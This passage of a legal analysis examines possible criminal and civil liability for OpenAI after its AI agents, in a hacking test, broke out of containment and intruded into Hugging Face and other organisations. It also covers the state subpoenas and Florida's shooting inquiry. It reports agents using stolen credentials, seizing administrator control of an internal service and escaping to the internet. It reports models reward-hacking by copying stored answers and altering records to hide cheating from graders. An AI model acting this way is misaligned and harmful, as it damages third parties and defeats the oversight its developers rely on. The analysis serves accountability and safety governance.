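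Lawyers disagree about how far the statute reaches. Cohen and colleagues, of the law firm Ballard Spahr, think a prosecutor has a plausible case. They rely on a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". In their view, a company could be reckless if it disabled the safeguards on a model with strong hacking skills and left the model a path to outside networks.

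They also cite two earlier cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a judge found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent even though the company had not planned the damage caused by its remote software update.

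This argument has a serious weakness. In the provision they cite, recklessness applies to the damage, but the access must be intentional. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to the cars. But OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained, even if it did so badly.

Alston & Bird is more doubtful about prosecution in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). The firm expects prosecutors to have little trouble with a user who ordered an agent to hack, but great trouble proving intent when the agent did something nobody anticipated or authorised. If the user gave vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, much would depend on whether the user could have foreseen the break-in.

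But the firm assumes that an agent's surprising conduct has no precedent. Its analysis could change if a company ignored warnings, disabled safety controls, granted excessive permissions or was willfully blind. OpenAI had disabled some controls and received warnings. To prove willful blindness, a prosecutor would still have to show that a particular person thought the agents were very likely entering other companies' computers but avoided finding out.

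Investigators looking for that person would probably start with the events of May. On 26 May, in unrelated research, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository and relay traffic through Hugging Face's site. At about the same time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. OpenAI has not said that anyone on the team knew about the credentials. If someone did, and let similar work continue, prosecutors would have a much better case.

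A civil claim would be easier than a criminal prosecution. Alston & Bird describes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI browser allegedly kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon withdrew permission. A judge found that Amazon was likely to win on some claims and granted an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. California has also barred civil defendants from avoiding liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the California law changes what a federal prosecutor must prove.

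In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. The order makes an investigation more likely, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and not a lawyer, described the difficulty in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*: "it's that you knowingly hack a website". Both law firms note that no court has yet decided a criminal case of this kind.

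### OpenAI's program under the prosecutors' tests

Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators found messages showing that an engineer realised on 11 July that the agents were inside Hugging Face and let them continue so that the test could finish. That would supply the missing intent. The engineer would have been doing their job and trying to help the company, so OpenAI could be guilty too. Prosecutors would then examine OpenAI's compliance program.

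| Question | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the framework foresee the risk? | Favourable | Cybersecurity was one of its three tracked risks |
| Did it cover internal use? | Favourable, but only just | It promised isolation, but monitoring of research was thin |
| Who approved the evaluation? | Unknown | OpenAI has not named anyone |
| Was it clear who could stop it? | Unfavourable | OpenAI was still clarifying this in August |
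| Did the company detect the intrusion? | Unfavourable | Hugging Face found it first |
| Was the August review honest about technical causes? | Favourable | It disclosed damaging facts |
| Was it honest about people's decisions? | Unknown | That review was unfinished |
| Was the disclosure voluntary? | Probably unfavourable | Law enforcement already knew about the attack |

On these facts, a prosecutor would probably give OpenAI more credit for its repairs than for the program it had in July.

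Foresight would be the strongest part of OpenAI's defense. The Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold describes a model that can attack well-defended systems without human help, which is close to what happened. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached that threshold. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra, a different model from the prototype in the attack, had reached it.

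When the prototype reached the threshold could matter a great deal. If OpenAI already had evidence in June that the prototype was Critical, the duty to halt development may have applied before the attack. OpenAI could answer that it was running the test to find out how capable the model was. That is a fair answer about the threshold, but it does not address the danger of the test itself. A developer that suspects a model may be able to break out of any environment should prepare for it to escape from the laboratory during testing.

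The frameworks covered internal use, and OpenAI ran these tests in an isolated environment, as it had promised, but supervision inside that environment was much weaker. OpenAI uses software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had concentrated this monitoring on staff who used models for coding, not on research tests. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, but that does not explain why nobody was watching more closely while the filters were off.

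After the incident, OpenAI ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses in its products. With these in place, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Prosecutors might conclude that OpenAI had kept its best protections for customers and used weaker ones for its most dangerous work. OpenAI could reply that those protections would have distorted the measurement, but it would have to show that someone had considered this before the test began.

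### Who could have stopped the test

The decisions before the attack would be harder for OpenAI to defend. Its responders had linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym on 27 June and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal service for software packages failed, they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

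The responders had some authority, since they could shut down a service that researchers relied on. But someone allowed the tests to restart within two days of the discovery of a serious compromise. Prosecutors would want to know who that was and whether the person had heard about the forbidden internet access in May. One team had seen part of the problem weeks earlier, but OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' communications had not been "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

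In its August plan, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for actions such as pausing a test, isolating a system and approving a restart. This is a sensible fix, but it suggests that these rights had not been clear enough. An engineer on call at the weekend needs to know whether they may stop an expensive experiment.

OpenAI has since given the staff who receive the most serious alerts the option to end an experiment. If the teams cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. A prosecutor could easily test this rule by comparing the time of each alert with the time of each pause.

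### How the companies found the intrusions

None of OpenAI's controls caught the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July came six days after the agents had taken the code, and it concerned OpenAI's own systems. Fifteen state attorneys general emphasised this in a letter to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also repeated press reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Those reports relied partly on anonymous sources, but investigators could check them against OpenAI's logs.

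OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it had installed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence that it fixed the problem, but it is much less helpful to a judge assessing the program as it stood in July. Prosecutors would ask whether OpenAI could have switched on the same monitoring before it started the test.

Anthropic's detection was no better, since it found its intrusions only because a competitor's trouble prompted it to look. But Anthropic deserves some credit for deciding to look, and it could probably have kept quiet about the intrusions that two of the organisations hadn't noticed.

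### Whether the August review was honest

The ECCP calls for an "adequate and honest" analysis of root causes, and OpenAI was unusually candid about the technical ones in its report. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally rewarded cheating during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward.

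OpenAI disclosed facts that hurt it, including the missed alerts, and admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made those signals its headline. A company that wanted only to protect itself would have left these facts out.

The report contains much less about the people involved. OpenAI limited it to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how staff had responded. It did not explain why the responders thought the test could continue in June, or what the person who approved the restart in July knew. The models' excessive persistence may be a good root cause for an engineer, but a prosecutor also needs to know why employees who had evidence of a problem continued testing.

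Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the main findings. OpenAI says CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers, so some of that work may be privileged. If OpenAI wanted full credit for the review, it would need to give prosecutors the underlying facts, even if it kept the lawyers' advice confidential.

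One of the safety employees whom OpenAI fired that autumn had been its contact for METR and Redwood, according to Duball. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. Prosecutors would want to know what the employees had shared and whether the reviewers could have obtained it through official channels. If not, the firing would raise doubts about how open the review had been.

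The problem was also larger than the Hugging Face case. In late July, OpenAI described a small number of cases in which models used exposed credentials on other services. By 30 September, it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about its models' behaviour. The August review therefore explained only part of what a prosecutor would ask about. This does not show that the July statement was dishonest, because the investigation was still going on.

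### Whether OpenAI came forward voluntarily

OpenAI announced its role about a day after its staff made the connection, which is fast for a large company. However, the Corporate Enforcement Policy requires a company to disclose misconduct before the Justice Department knows about it. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, and the fifteen attorneys general identified the agency as the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department.

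OpenAI could argue that the FBI knew about an attack but not who was behind it, and that the attacker's identity was the most valuable fact in the case. This argument is reasonable, but Hugging Face was also getting close to identifying the attacker. When the companies spoke on 20 July, Hugging Face's own investigation had already turned up the internet address of one of OpenAI's internal services. A prosecutor could say that OpenAI came forward when it was about to be exposed.

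A blog post is also not a report to the Justice Department. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement about the incident, but the date of the first contact is not public. If OpenAI called federal prosecutors on 20 July, it might at least get the more lenient terms for a near miss. It would also have to hand over the evidence against the engineer in the invented case.

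OpenAI may have a stronger claim for some of the later incidents. If it found one before the victim did and promptly told the department, it could meet the definition. Anthropic could meet it in the same way for the two intrusions that the victims had missed. Telling only the victim would not be enough for either company.

### The argument over California's AI law

A disclosure is not voluntary if California's SB 53 already requires it. KQED concluded that the law did not require a report in this case because nobody had been killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

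The point about testing is open to dispute. One part of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed this evaluation to bring out hacking, but it did not want the models to evade its own controls. Some of the earlier trouble in May happened during training, which is not an evaluation.

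The strongest point in OpenAI's favor is that breaking out is not necessarily deception. Its researchers found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating from automatic graders, but saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Lawyers could argue either way on whether tricking a company's grading software counts as deceiving the company.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but that the work was not finished. OpenAI's reasoning would matter more to a prosecutor than whether the law turned out to require a report. A dated memo explaining why the company thought it did not have to report would show that someone had considered the question. If nobody had done so within the law's 15-day limit, that would count against the program even if no report was due.

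### What the states have demanded

In August, the attorneys general of Iowa, Alabama, Florida, Texas and eleven other states wrote to OpenAI. They told it to preserve its records, stop this kind of hacking test and protect whistleblowers. They also wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy, but their letter was neither a subpoena nor a criminal accusation.

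Several authorities then went further:

- Alabama's subpoena belongs to a consumer-protection investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced it on 24 August.
- California opened an investigation in September and announced an "investigative subpoena" on 1 October, a term that does not reveal whether the inquiry is civil or criminal. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes it as part of a broader investigation of cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models. The lawsuit that California filed in November is civil.
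- Delaware also served an "investigative subpoena", as Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November. Whether that inquiry is civil or criminal has not been established publicly.
- The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers by the end of September. The commission enforces civil law and cannot bring criminal charges itself.

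A civil investigation can still collect evidence a prosecutor would want. In the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the state demanded the name of every OpenAI employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and all documents about those concerns. It also asked for the company's policies on safe evaluations and any complaints that such policies were missing. OpenAI must supply earlier versions of each document as well as the current one.

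Those requests closely resemble the ECCP's questions about reporting channels and revisions. If an employee had warned in June that the test environment was unsafe, and the company had fixed part of it, the file would help OpenAI. If a manager had told the employee to stop worrying, the file could help prove recklessness or willful blindness.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's investigation concerns an April 2025 shooting in which a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. According to PBS News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, the alleged attackers in two Florida cases reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes.

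Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened the criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. According to Particle News' *Coalition of State Attorneys General Subpoenas OpenAI*, a summary on a news site, his office subpoenaed training materials, operating guidelines and records of cooperation with law enforcement. The subpoenas covered 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, so investigators could compare OpenAI's rules before the shooting with its rules a year later.

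The most natural legal theory is aiding and abetting. Under Florida law, a person who helps or encourages a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. A chatbot's answer may have assisted the gunman, but somebody at OpenAI would normally need to have intended the crime, as in a federal case. An employee who never saw the conversation could not have intended the crime.

Prosecutors could also consider manslaughter, which in Florida includes causing a death by "culpable negligence", broadly meaning reckless disregard for human life. They would need to show that people at OpenAI consciously ignored a grave danger, though not that anyone there knew about this particular user. They would also need to show that ignoring the danger caused the deaths, even though the gunman made his own decision to shoot. That would be very hard if ChatGPT had only given him information he could easily have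 found elsewhere.

OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals, and that it had cooperated with law enforcement in both shooting cases. If the records confirm this, it would be harder to argue that the company wanted or encouraged violence. But the records would also raise an awkward question for OpenAI: if the model detected that a user needed help, did any of the company's systems check whether other people were in danger?

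Florida also filed a civil lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing serious risks from the public and suppressing internal safety warnings. These are allegations in a separate case with a lower standard of proof, but they could matter to the criminal investigation because a suppressed warning about violent users would be some of the best evidence of recklessness.

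The criminal investigation was still active in June. As of early December, there are no publicly known charges, and Uthmeier has been seeking new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots help criminals.

### Why other safety policies would matter more in Florida

OpenAI could present the Preparedness Framework to Florida's prosecutors, but it would be relevant to few of their questions. A shooting in which one man kills two people is far below the scale of harm that this framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework address, and it is outside the kinds of risk they cover. A model could pass every test in both documents and still give a troubled user practical advice about a shooting.

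If OpenAI had no other policies, this would be a weakness in its risk assessment under the federal criteria, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably have some who are planning violence. Florida's prosecutors do not have to use those criteria, but a jury considering recklessness would look at much the same facts.

The records Florida requested are a better guide to what OpenAI would need. Training materials could show how the company taught ChatGPT to respond to someone who mentions weapons and seems in crisis. OpenAI's operating guidelines could show when software flags a conversation, whether a person then reads it, and who may suspend the account. Its rules on law enforcement could show how certain or immediate a threat must be before someone calls the police.

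OpenAI would need evidence that staff followed each rule. If the gunman's messages triggered an alert and a reviewer closed it after ten seconds, prosecutors would ask how many alerts the reviewer had to handle that day, whether anyone checked closed cases, and whether managers had refused a request for more staff. If the messages triggered no alert, prosecutors would ask whether OpenAI had tested its detection on conversations about ordinary shootings, or mainly on requests for help with biological weapons.

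People ask about guns because they hunt, write novels or are afraid of someone, and a company that sent all their messages to the police would do a great deal of harm. A careful policy would therefore allow some mistakes. OpenAI's best defence in Florida would be a record showing that trained people had set a sensible threshold for reporting, applied it to this user and changed it when it failed.
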